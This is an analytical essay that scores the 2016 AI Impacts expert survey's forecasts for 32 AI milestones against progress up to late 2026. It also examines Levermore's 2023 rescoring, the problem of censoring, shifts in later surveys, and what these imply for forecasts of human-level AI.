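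Aurora began with daytime runs in good weather and added night driving that summer. By early 2026 it had extended its routes to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth, and said its software could handle rain and fog. One human driver could not legally make that trip without an overnight stop, because drivers must take a long rest after 11 hours of driving. Kodiak has run trucks with nobody on board since the start of 2025, but on private roads in the Texas oil fields.

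Aurora reported about 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 without a crash that its system had caused. This is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show how the system compares with human drivers on fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States are involved in somewhat under two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would almost certainly have had none in 250,000 miles either. It would take about 170 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the system is at least as safe as human drivers.

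Driverless trucks run mostly on wide, well-mapped highways in warm states, and people do much of the work at either end. A well-funded laboratory might extend this to snow and city streets within a year, but nobody has yet done so or published figures showing that a driverless truck costs less overall. Automation of the occupation is *not shown*. The 2016 forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2027, so it is still pending, but it seems unlikely to arrive in time unless highway driving counts as the whole job.

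### Shops and operating theatres

The respondents presumably had in mind a salesperson in a physical shop, who sells goods but also fetches other sizes, notices confused customers and tidies the shelves. In a clothes shop this work includes folding, so the occupation can hardly be fully automatable while the laundry milestone is unmet. If the occupation consisted only of selling goods, machines would have been doing it for decades, since online shops already sell a great deal without a salesperson, and more cheaply.

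Anthropic partly tested the commercial side in 2025, when it let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Newer models did much better later that year. None of this required serving strangers face to face, so the occupation is *not shown* and pending until 2031.

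Surgery has better experiments but is much further from automation. In most hospital "robotic surgery", a surgeon controls every instrument remotely. In January 2022 Hamed Saeidi and colleagues reported that their robot had stitched together the intestines of living pigs, following plans that a person had selected. In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues described a robot that closed and cut a duct and an artery by itself, which is one phase of a gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight organs, though more slowly than a surgeon.

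Those organs came from dead pigs, so nothing bled or moved with the animal's breathing. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%. The phase consisted of 17 steps, and a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 17 84% of the time. A surgeon also decides whether to operate and treats complications afterwards. Automation of this occupation is *not shown*, and the earliest forecast date for it is 2053.

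## All thirty-two milestones scored together

By late 2026, AI had met six of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey as worded and had done the core of another 17. The respondents' answers imply that between 13 and 18 should have been feasible by then, which is too many if only the six count and too few if the other 17 count as well.

### Levermore's score from 2023

Levermore scored all 32 milestones in early 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had met 10 of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Because the feasibility test allows a year of work to reach a milestone, he compared his verdicts with the probabilities the experts had given for 5.5 years after the survey.

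He measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, which give only three dates per milestone. Between those dates, he rounded the probability down to that of the last date passed. For the Python milestone, the experts gave a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. At 5.5 years the 10% date had passed but the 50% date had not, so he treated the forecast as 10%. He judged the milestone met, which makes the squared gap (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. A straight line between the first two points would have given a 24% chance and a squared gap of 0.57.

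Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the experts, but it helped them whenever a milestone was unmet. For ordinary translation they had given 10% within 3 years and 50% within 7, so a straight line puts the chance at 35% and the squared gap at 0.12. Rounding cut that to 0.01. Under his rule, 24 milestones count as 10% forecasts (six of them met), seven as 50% and one as 90% (also met), which gives

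(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

With straight lines for all 32 milestones, the score is 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

He then checked whether slower or faster forecasts would have scored better. He found that the experts would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rule as written to his published table gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead, perhaps because his spreadsheet handled chances below 10% differently. The actual forecasts still score better than both alternatives, but by a smaller margin.

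When he randomly reassigned the experts' dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that they knew which kinds of AI would progress fastest, though he shuffled the dates only once.

### Why six early arrivals can fit a good forecast

Levermore's table can be divided into milestones whose 50% date had passed and those not yet due. He guessed a probability for each group of forecasts to get his rough estimate of nine expected milestones, and the same guesses can be added up separately for each set.

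| | Milestones | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date already passed | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 50% date still to come | 24 | 4.1 | 6 |
| All | 32 | 9.4 | 10 |

Six of the 24 milestones whose 50% dates had not yet arrived were reached early. The experts had given these milestones an average chance of about 17% of arriving early, so about four would have been normal. Among the milestones whose 50% dates had passed, about one fewer was reached than expected. With numbers this small, neither difference means much.

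### The disputed verdicts

The score also depends heavily on a few judgments about which milestones were met. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave the experts 0.19. Alexander, who was working on a similar project, questioned several verdicts in the comments. Levermore then stopped counting StarCraft as met and started counting explaining a machine's moves, so the total stayed at ten.

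The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared gap of 0.25 whether or not the milestone counts as reached. The other change raised the score by 0.025, because the experts had in effect given that milestone only a 10% chance. Two more changes of that kind would have pushed the score above 0.25, making it worse than the score from forecasting 50% for every milestone.

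Readers pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably already write a good school essay, and Levermore calculated that counting that milestone as reached would raise the score to 0.24. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models did not qualify for the Python milestone because they had seen quicksort in training, which would bring the score back down to 0.19. Levermore thought the milestone's wording restricted only what the system receives with the task.

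Another reader objected that Levermore checked what laboratories had done, while the survey asked what they could do. Levermore agreed that this made his verdicts conservative. He guessed, though he put little weight on it, that there was a 40 to 50% chance that top laboratories would have achieved two of four unmet milestones (Angry Birds, 20-minute Atari, laundry and Go with limited practice) if they had tried a year earlier.

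The only later rescoring of the full set seems to be Alexander's own, also from 2023. He found the 2016 forecasts too early for six milestones and too late for six, and concluded that they had no consistent bias. But his table seems to contain at least eight forecasts that were too early, three for milestones that had arrived after their forecast date and five for milestones that were overdue. He wrote that the experts had been badly wrong only about Angry Birds, the one unmet milestone whose 90% date had passed. By mid-2026 the 90% dates of nine milestones had passed, which allows a much better test.

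### The verdicts in late 2026

The table below lists the milestones in order of forecast date. If a milestone has been partly met, the date shown for reaching it is when AI did the core of the task, and the last column refers to the full wording. The forecasts come from Grace and colleagues, except the one for grouping unseen objects, which is a raw median.

| Milestone | 50% year | Verdict | Demonstration date | Status |
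|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019 | Not shown | – | Late |
| World Series of Poker | 2020 | In part | July 2019 | Late |
| Group unseen objects | 2020 | As worded | February 2020 | Early |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | In part | October 2022 | Late |
| StarCraft 2 | 2022 | In part | October 2019 | Late |
| Learn to sort long lists | 2022 | Not shown | – | Late |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | Not shown | – | Late |
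| Factoid questions | 2023 | In part | February 2023 | Late |
| Transcribe speech | 2024 | As worded | February 2024 | Early |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2024 | In part | July 2024 | Late |
| Phone banking | 2024 | In part | February 2024 | Late |
| Simple Python code | 2024 | In part | July 2021 | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not shown | – | Late |
| All Atari games | 2025 | As worded | March 2020 | Early |
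| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | In part | May 2022 | Late |
| Recognize an object seen once | 2025 | In part | 2022 | Late |
| School history essay | 2026 | As worded | March 2023 | Early |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | In part | By February 2023 | Late |
| Translate speech learned from subtitles | 2026 | Not shown | – | Late |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | As worded | November 2022 | Early |
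| Explain a machine's moves | 2026 | In part | November 2022 | Late |
| Song by a particular artist | 2027 | In part | Spring 2024 | Pending |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | In part | Summer 2026 | Pending |
| Filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | In part | March 2020 | Pending |
| Outrun people over 5 km | 2028 | As worded | April 2026 | Early |
| Random new game in ten minutes | 2028 | Not shown | – | Pending |
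| Physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | In part | October 2025 | Pending |
| Translate from one bilingual document | 2033 | Not shown | – | Pending |
| Go with a human's number of games | 2034 | Not shown | – | Pending |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Not shown | – | Pending |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | In part | By September 2026 | Pending |
| Theorems for top journals | 2059 | In part | September 2026 | Pending |

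As worded, six milestones are early, 16 are late and ten are pending.

Leaving out explaining moves, the first 20 milestones had all passed their 50% year by mid-2026. A calibrated forecaster would expect about ten of them to have arrived before that year. On the strict reading, which counts only milestones met as worded, five did. On the lenient reading, which also counts milestones where AI has done the core of the task, 13 did, and two more (translation and laundry) arrived within a year after their 50% date. If the milestones were independent, the count for a calibrated forecaster would fall between 6 and 14 about 95% of the time. On that assumption, the strict count is slightly too low to be explained by chance, and the lenient count is compatible with good calibration. The milestones are not independent, however, so the true range is wider.

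### The censoring problem

The biggest misses are a poor guide to the forecasts as a whole. AI reached the core of the two mathematics milestones decades before their 50% years, but no milestone can yet be that late. The earliest 50% year was 2019, so even Angry Birds is only about seven years late.

Statisticians call data like these censored, because the study ends before all the outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2050. If one arrives in 2026 and the other nine are still pending, she is perfectly calibrated so far. But someone who looks only at the milestone that arrived, 24 years before her 50% date, will conclude that her forecasts are decades too late.

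AI has reached the core of 23 of the 32 milestones, on average almost five years earlier than researchers expected. The two mathematics milestones account for over half of that total lead, and without them the average is about two and a half years. Even this figure is too high, because it leaves out the nine milestones that AI has not reached at all.

### Chances given for 2026 and what happened

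The fixed-years answers avoid the censoring problem because they give the chance that each milestone would be feasible within ten years (by mid-2026). Levermore left these answers out in 2023 because none of their dates had arrived.

The table below groups the milestones by the median chance AI Impacts reported of each being reached within ten years. It includes demonstrations from later in 2026, such as the September mathematics results, because a lab that succeeded then could have done the work within a year of mid-2026.

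| Median chance by mid-2026 | Milestones | Expected | Met as worded | Met at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 9 | 1.4 | 1 (11%) | 5 (56%) |
| 27.5% to 40% | 7 | 2.4 | 2 (29%) | 5 (71%) |
| 50% | 9 | 4.5 | 2 (22%) | 8 (89%) |
| 55% to 90% | 7 | 4.7 | 1 (14%) | 5 (71%) |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 6 (19%) | 23 (72%) |

The expected total of about 13 is roughly twice the strict count and a little over half the lenient one. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing were more optimistic. Applying Levermore's rounding rule to their medians at ten years instead of 5.5 gives an expected total of 18. Weighting the two framings equally gives about 15 or 16.

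The right count probably lies between the two readings, because the partial verdicts differ a lot. Translation, Python, poker and the Putnam are partial mostly because the required test is missing, and a top laboratory could very likely have passed it by now. For others, such as laundry and theorems, systems still don't meet part of the requirement. Adding the first four to the six milestones already counted as met gives ten, which would mean the respondents were somewhat too optimistic. Counting half of the 17 partial verdicts as met would instead give 14 or 15, close to what they expected.

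The forecasts look worse when judged on which milestones would arrive. In a good set of forecasts, the share met rises steadily from the top row to the bottom, but here it rises at first and then falls. The forecasts gave an average chance of 43% to the six milestones met as worded and 40% to the other 26. On the lenient reading, the averages are 42% for those met and 36% for the rest. Levermore's shuffle suggested in 2023 that the experts could tell which milestones would come sooner, but three years later there is little sign that they could.

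The Brier scores for these ten-year forecasts are also poor, at 0.23 on the strict reading and 0.32 on the lenient one. The two mathematics milestones add a lot to the lenient score because the median respondent gave each only a 5% chance. Angry Birds, at 90%, adds the most to the strict score.

Respondents were most clearly overconfident in the other framing. By mid-2026 nine milestones had passed the date by which the median respondent gave them a 90% chance, so at least eight should have been feasible. AI had met six at least in part, but only one of those as worded (grouping unseen objects). It had not met the other three even in part (Angry Birds, 20-minute Atari and learning to sort). Laboratories had little reason to attempt some of these, so the true shortfall is probably smaller. But for many tasks, respondents also did not know how strictly someone would later read the conditions,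 and a 90% forecast leaves little room for that uncertainty.

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid most of these disputes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a different survey was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. But those forecasters predicted only about a year ahead, so their accuracy doesn't show that anyone could have done as well over ten years.

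### Which kinds of task came sooner

In 2023, Levermore had the impression that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The ten-year medians allow a rough check of this.

| Kind of task | Milestones | Expected by mid-2026 | Met as worded | Met at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
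| Language | 7 | 2.7 | 2 | 5 |
| Programming | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Songs, speech, images and fiction | 8 | 3.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Games | 9 | 4.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Physical tasks and phone banking | 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the pattern depends on whether partly reached milestones count as reached. If they do (the lenient reading), respondents underestimated progress the most for songs, speech and images in absolute terms, and for mathematics in relative terms. If they don't (the strict reading), respondents overestimated progress on every kind of task, though only slightly for language.

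The mathematics result depends the most on how strictly the milestones are scored. AI's great progress in mathematics is undisputed, but neither milestone has been met as worded, so a strict scorer would record no surprise. Still, it would be odd to call the 2059 forecast for publishable theorems accurate just because AI does not yet choose its own theorems. The question combined several abilities, and AI acquired the one that most respondents presumably considered hardest decades before the date they forecast for all of them together.

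Levermore counted both programming milestones as met, which made AI progress in coding look fast. The 2016 survey provides very little evidence about coding, because it had only two programming milestones and both are disputed. The 2023 survey's programming milestones give better evidence, but respondents made those forecasts after ChatGPT was released.

Robotics no longer looks uniformly slow. The three milestones that need a robot (running, laundry and LEGO) had three different results, so they don't support a general claim about robots.

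The finding about games holds up better. Two of the nine milestones in that group, explaining moves and finding physical laws, are more about explanation and science than about playing well. For the other seven, the ten-year medians add up to about 3.5 expected successes. AI met one as worded, or three if partial successes count, which is below the forecast either way. The fixed-probabilities answers imply about five successes, a larger gap. The shortfall may be partly because the big laboratories lost interest in games after 2019.

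### The 2022 and 2023 forecasts

It is too early to score the later surveys in the same way. In Alexander's list of median answers from 2022, only five of the 32 dates had clearly passed by late 2026. Of those five milestones, AI has met two as worded (the essay and grouping unseen objects) and two in part (Python and StarCraft), and has not been shown to meet the fifth (Angry Birds). A calibrated forecaster would expect two or three successes out of five.

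That match overstates how accurate the 2022 respondents were. Before they answered, AI had already grouped unseen objects and done the core of the Python and StarCraft milestones, so the correct date for much of that work was in the past. AI met all six of the milestones now met as worded before their 2022 median dates, and it met two of them, grouping and Atari, before the survey began.

Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey as early and none as on time or late. This is partly because he was writing in 2023, before any of the survey's median dates, so no milestone could yet have been late. But that doesn't explain why, by his figures, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did,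 so the weak ranking in the 2016 forecasts is not unique to that survey.

Grace and colleagues did not publish the 2023 survey's probabilities for 2026. Of the seven milestones they added in that survey, AI has met one as worded (fine-tuning a language model) and five in part, and has not been shown to meet the seventh, wiring a house. Progress looks very fast against forecasts that run as late as 2050, partly because of censoring. Four of the seven milestones have 50% years in 2035 or later, so they cannot yet be late.

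## How the forecasts moved when the same milestones were asked again

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Because the two surveys were fourteen months apart, the average time from the survey to the expected date fell by about 2.2 years.

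Grace and colleagues count 18 tasks whose forecast dates had changed since 2016, 15 of them to later dates and 3 to earlier ones. They do not name in their main text which of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones these were.

Three of the 32 had certainly moved earlier by 2023: the best-seller (from 2049 to 2033 or earlier), the Putnam (from 2050 to 2033 or earlier) and publishable theorems (from 2059 to 2045). If the 18 include all three, the other 15 must all have moved later. The number 18 may come from the main chart in the 2017 paper, which showed a selection of the milestones.

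### Later dates and shorter waits

A forecast date can move later even when respondents expect a shorter wait. Someone who says "ten years" in 2016 and "five years" in 2022 has halved their estimate, but the date has moved from 2026 to 2027. Grace described the 2022 forecast for HLMI as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, although the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

The table shows raw medians for five milestones. The 2022 figures come from Alexander's list, except the Top 40 song figure, which is Levermore's rough reading of the data.

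| Milestone | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2022 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| School history essay | 7 years | 3 years | 2 years later |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 years | 5 years | 4 years later |
| Open-ended factual questions | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year later |
| Top 40 song | 10 years | about 5 years | about 1 year later |
| Questions without definite answers | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years later |

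The forecast dates for all five milestones moved later, but the expected wait became shorter for four of them. For the fifth, answering questions without definite answers, the wait was about the same as it had been six years earlier.

For many milestones, the forecast date could hardly have moved any way but later. By October 2023, eight of the 2016 forecast dates had already passed, from Angry Birds (2019) to factoid questions (2023). A forecast can't give a date before the day of the survey, so these eight had to move later even if every respondent thought the task was finished. Another 13 dates would have stayed the same only if the new forecast wait was less than three years. An average that short was unlikely because half the answers come from the fixed-years framing, where the earliest date is ten years away.

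The count of 15 later and 3 earlier is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers had lost confidence. The eleven milestones with 2016 dates of 2027 or later are more informative, because those dates could move either earlier or later. The three milestones that certainly moved earlier are all among these eleven.

### Finished tasks with future dates

AI Impacts never removed milestones from the list after they were reached, so respondents could still give future dates for them. By February 2020, for example, a system had grouped pictures of unseen objects, but the median respondent in 2022 still expected this to happen in the future. In the first survey, the median forecast for beating professional testers at all Atari games was 2026. The median forecast in the 2022 survey was no earlier, although Agent57 had succeeded two years before.

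Levermore counted the grouping milestone as met but not the Atari milestone, so the 2022 respondents were wrong about grouping by his verdicts as well.

In the comments on Levermore's post, a reader called the 2022 version "total garbage". The reader complained that respondents had put several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached before the survey, about five years away. Alexander later made much the same point.

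Levermore replied that many of the forecasts did look bad, though he had only glanced at the data. He thought some of the medians were "not terrible", such as those for the Top 40 song and open-ended questions, where the expected wait had become much shorter. (He put the wait for open-ended questions at about three years, while Alexander's list has five.) But many milestones he had judged met still had waits above zero, so if his verdicts were right, the experts seemed "pretty poorly clued up" on recent work across the field.

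The criticism is fairer for grouping, which respondents could have looked up, than for ChatGPT's tasks. It also matters more for short forecasts, because being three years behind on the state of the art will make a respondent badly misjudge a task that AI can almost do but will make little difference to a forecast for 2050.

An aggregate forecast can also lie in the future when many respondents know that a task is finished. Suppose 40% of them answer that AI can do it now, and each of the other 60% gives it an even chance within ten years. With gamma curves of shape 2, as in the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, the average reaches 50% when

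0.4 + 0.6 × F(t) = 0.5

so F(t) has to be about 17%, which happens after about 4.4 years. If only 20% know, the wait is about 7.8 years. The wait falls to zero only when at least half of the respondents consider the task done. And if the share who know stays at 40%, a survey a year later will give 4.4 years again, and the date will have moved a year further away.

### Which dates moved after ChatGPT

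Grace and colleagues ranked the tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates were in 2023 than in 2022. Among the tasks expected soonest, the date for writing best-selling fiction moved the most. The next largest changes, in order, were for translating from one bilingual document, competing in the Putnam math competition, writing simple Python code, answering questions without definite answers, answering open-ended factual questions and explaining a machine's moves in a game. A language model might do all of these tasks, and respondents in 2023 had been able to use one for almost a year.

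At the other end are eleven tasks that are presumably the eleven whose dates moved later:

- five games: StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, poker and both Atari milestones
- two robot tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO
- learning to sort, grouping unseen objects, filming from a new angle and the school essay

The truck driver's job doesn't fit this reading of the ranking. It is among these eleven tasks, but Grace and colleagues write that the dates for all four occupations moved earlier.

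By October 2023, AI had done at least the core of seven of the eleven milestones. StarCraft is last in the ranking, so its date probably moved later by more than any other. AlphaStar had reached the game's top league four years earlier. The forecast wait for the essay was only about three years in 2022, so its date would have moved earlier only if the wait had dropped below about two.

### Five possible explanations

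Some respondents may have read the conditions strictly. AlphaStar did not play from video, Pluribus did not play under tournament rules, and robots still fold clothes more slowly than shop workers, so a careful respondent could have known about these systems and still put the milestones in the future. The forecast dates would then keep moving later for as long as nobody worked on the missing condition, which is roughly what happened in games after 2019. But strict reading doesn't explain the forecasts for grouping unseen objects, because the wording of that milestone has little ambiguity.

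The Python milestone suggests that respondents' lack of knowledge also played a part. OpenAI's Codex had done the core of this milestone in 2021, before the 2022 survey, but its forecast date was among those that fell furthest a year later. Models had become better at programming in the meantime, but another likely reason is that many respondents who had never read the Codex paper had by then asked a chatbot for code. Researchers in other subfields had no similar exposure to Agent57 or the grouping systems, and the dates for those milestones did not fall.

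Machine learning is a broad field, and the organisers assigned the tasks at random, so someone who works on medical images may get a question about StarCraft and know no more about it than a layperson.

Respondents may also have answered quickly. Only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspected that respondents were "choosing not to think about this too hard", though he was writing about HLMI and full automation, not the milestones.

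The effect of framing fits this suspicion. In 2023, people who named a year for HLMI expected it in 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34. A well-considered forecast should depend less on how the question is asked. But the answers weren't entirely careless, since respondents in every survey expected AI to fold laundry well before it could prove publishable theorems.

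A more specific kind of carelessness would be answering "five to ten years" out of habit. If people simply repeated the same waits, every date would move later by exactly the time between the surveys. That would be about six years from 2016 to 2022, but only one of the five milestones in the table above moved that far. From 2022 to 2023, all 32 dates would have moved later by a little over a year, but 21 moved earlier. So habit can't be the main explanation, though it may account for individual tasks such as Angry Birds, where the expected wait was three years in 2016, about three years again in a 2019 survey, and at most about four in 2022.

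Finally, the respondents differed between surveys, since each survey went to researchers who had recently published and the field was growing fast. The 2023 survey also added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, and Grace and colleagues checked whether this had changed the results. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Dropout rates differed too, as 27% of those who started the 2022 survey did not finish it, compared with 5% in 2023. The 2022 sample might therefore have been more patient or more interested in the subject, but that seems unlikely to have moved the Python and StarCraft forecasts in opposite directions.

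### What the public data could settle

Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers and the full list of questions, so anyone could count how many respondents gave a wait at or near zero. For grouping unseen objects, a large cluster near zero and another around ten years would mean that some people knew the result and others did not. A single cluster around five years would mean that hardly anyone thought the task was finished.

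If the data files keep each respondent's answers together, comparing those answers would show whether people answered out of habit. Each respondent answered questions about four tasks, and someone who gave the same three numbers for Angry Birds and for publishable theorems was probably not thinking about either task.

Respondents who read the question strictly are harder to tell apart from those who didn't know about a result, since both would give a future date. The survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. If specialists in game-playing dated StarCraft as late as everyone else did, they presumably had the video condition in mind. If they dated it much earlier, the others probably didn't know about AlphaStar. But each task got only about 250 answers, so an area with a tenth of the respondents would supply about 25, and the organisers may have removed people's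 areas from the public files to protect their identity.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* encourages readers to look at the raw answers. It focuses on when AI could automate all tasks or occupations, but much the same methods should work for the milestones. Even the raw answers wouldn't show whether a respondent thought AI could already do what a milestone describes. A future survey could ask this about each milestone.

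### The only people who answered twice

One survey followed the same people over time. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and matched 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers.

In 2016, the 49 respondents as a group expected HLMI in 2062. In 2019 they expected it in 2076, so the wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The change is not statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no support to the idea that forecasts move later only because newcomers replace earlier respondents.

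Only 14% of the 49 people who replied again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. This difference could make the group's forecast dates later in both years, but it could not explain why they changed.

Zhang's team also surveyed a new sample in 2019 and used 296 of the responses for its forecasts. This group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the team calculated from the 2016 data. However, the 2019 survey used an easier definition, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. If opinions had not changed since 2016, the 2019 date should have been earlier.

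Several of the 2019 milestone forecasts were earlier than in 2016. The 2019 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* best-seller by 2034, and they also gave earlier dates for the LEGO and Top 40 song milestones. The 2019 question was about public results rather than feasibility, which should have produced later dates, so opinion may have changed more than the dates suggest. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that new language models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, may explain the shift for fiction. These results describe the 2019 respondents as a group, so they don't show that any of the 49 changed their minds about a task.

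The forecast for the best-seller milestone also depends on the method of averaging. Zhang and colleagues give its 2016 date as 2059, ten years later than the 2049 in the original paper. They drew one curve from the medians of respondents' shape and scale parameters, instead of averaging everyone's curves, which probably accounts for most of the difference. By their method, the forecast moved 25 years earlier between 2016 and 2019, from 2059 to 2034. Comparing their 2034 with the original 2049 would give a shift of only 15 years.

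The other comparisons in this section are between groups of mostly different people. Some researchers may well have answered in both 2022 and 2023, but the published results compare only each year's respondents as a whole.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, using the same six venues as in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

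| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% year for HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% year for FAOL | 2116 | 2098 |
| Gap between the two | 69 years | 56 years |

About fourteen months later, both dates had moved earlier again. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This adds to the concern about respondents' knowledge, since these researchers know best what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year.

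Neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio gives dates for the individual milestones. Those dates would be a good test of the explanations above. By December 2024 most respondents had presumably used a chatbot, and the essay milestone had been met more than a year and a half earlier. If they still put the essay several years away, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation, and it would be more likely that they read the milestone strictly or answered quickly. A future date for grouping unseen objects would be much less surprising, because no popular product had made that ability widely known.

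## What the record implies for the forecasts of human-level AI and full automation

In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2059 and to reach HLMI in 2061. AI achieved the core of the theorems milestone about 33 years early, which might suggest that HLMI will also come decades early. The same group made both forecasts at the same time, and if they underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, they may have underestimated it everywhere.

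Levermore drew a milder conclusion in 2023. The task forecasts had scored better than versions with waits 1.5 times shorter or longer. He took this as slight evidence against estimates for unresolved questions that differ from the experts' by more than that factor. Applying the factor to the 2016 survey's 45-year wait for HLMI gives a range from 2046 to 2084. He also warned that accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, and said he had found no evidence either way.

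### Rescaling the 2016 forecast

The simplest correction assumes that respondents misjudged HLMI by the same factor as they misjudged some task:

corrected wait = 45 years × (time the task took ÷ forecast wait for the task)

Respondents expected the Putnam milestone to take 33.8 years. If AxiomProver matched the best entrants on the December 2025 exam, the milestone took about 9.5 years, or 0.28 times as long as expected. Scaling the HLMI forecast by the same ratio gives a wait of 12.6 years and a date of about 2029. The safer Putnam date of September 2026 gives 2030.

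Folding laundry leads to a very different estimate. Respondents expected this milestone to take 5.6 years, but 10.5 years will have passed by the end of 2026 without a robot matching a shop worker's speed. The actual time is therefore at least 1.88 times the forecast, and applying that ratio to the HLMI forecast puts HLMI after 2100. Each further year without such a robot makes the estimate eight years later.

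| Milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Time taken (years) | Ratio | Rescaled HLMI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems for top journals (core only) | 43.4 | 10.3 | 0.24 | 2027 |
| Putnam competition | 33.8 | 9.5 | 0.28 | 2029 |
| All Atari games | 8.8 | 3.8 | 0.43 | 2035 |
| School history essay | 9.6 | 6.8 | 0.71 | 2048 |
| Outrun people over 5 km | 11.8 | 9.9 | 0.84 | 2054 |
| Transcribe speech | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.99 | 2060 |
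| Fold laundry | 5.6 | over 10.5 | over 1.88 | after 2100 |
| Angry Birds | 3 | over 10.5 | over 3.5 | after 2170 |

Respondents' errors varied too much between milestones to give a single correction factor for the HLMI forecast. Adjusting the forecast by the error on one milestone could produce almost any date, depending on the milestone chosen.

The rescaled date also depends on how strictly each milestone is judged. The theorems row counts only the core of the task, while the laundry row uses the full wording. If laundry is judged on its core too, it took 6.4 years and the rescaled date becomes 2067. Censoring limits the longest forecasts to small ratios so far, because only milestones reached well before their forecast dates can be counted.

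A fairer version uses all 32 milestones and treats the unmet ones as having taken at least as long as the time elapsed so far. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The direction of the correction depends on how strictly the milestones are judged. If partly met milestones count as reached, the median ratio is about 0.8 and HLMI moves from 2061 to about 2053. If only the six milestones met as worded count, the method implies that roughly three quarters of milestones take longer than forecast, and HLMI moves to some date after 2061.

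### The last task sets the date

Rescaling also ignores what HLMI means. HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when machines master the last one:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose there were only three tasks, and a forecaster expected them in 2030, 2045 and 2061. She would expect HLMI in 2061, when the last task is done. If the first two arrived in 2026, her forecasts for them would have been 4 and 19 years too late, but her HLMI date would still be 2061.

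When several hard tasks remain, the date by which each is very likely to be done matters more than its 50% year. If ten unrelated tasks remained, each would need about a 93% chance of being done by 2061 for all ten together to have a 50% chance. Respondents' forecasts for mathematics were too late, but the dates by which they gave milestones a 90% chance have mostly been too early. Of the nine milestones whose 90% dates have passed, AI has met only one as worded. On that evidence, the HLMI forecast could also be too early.

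HLMI also requires the machine to be cheaper than a human worker, a condition the milestones lack. A laboratory can reach a milestone by spending millions of dollars on one proof, but that would not be enough for HLMI if a person could do the same job for less.

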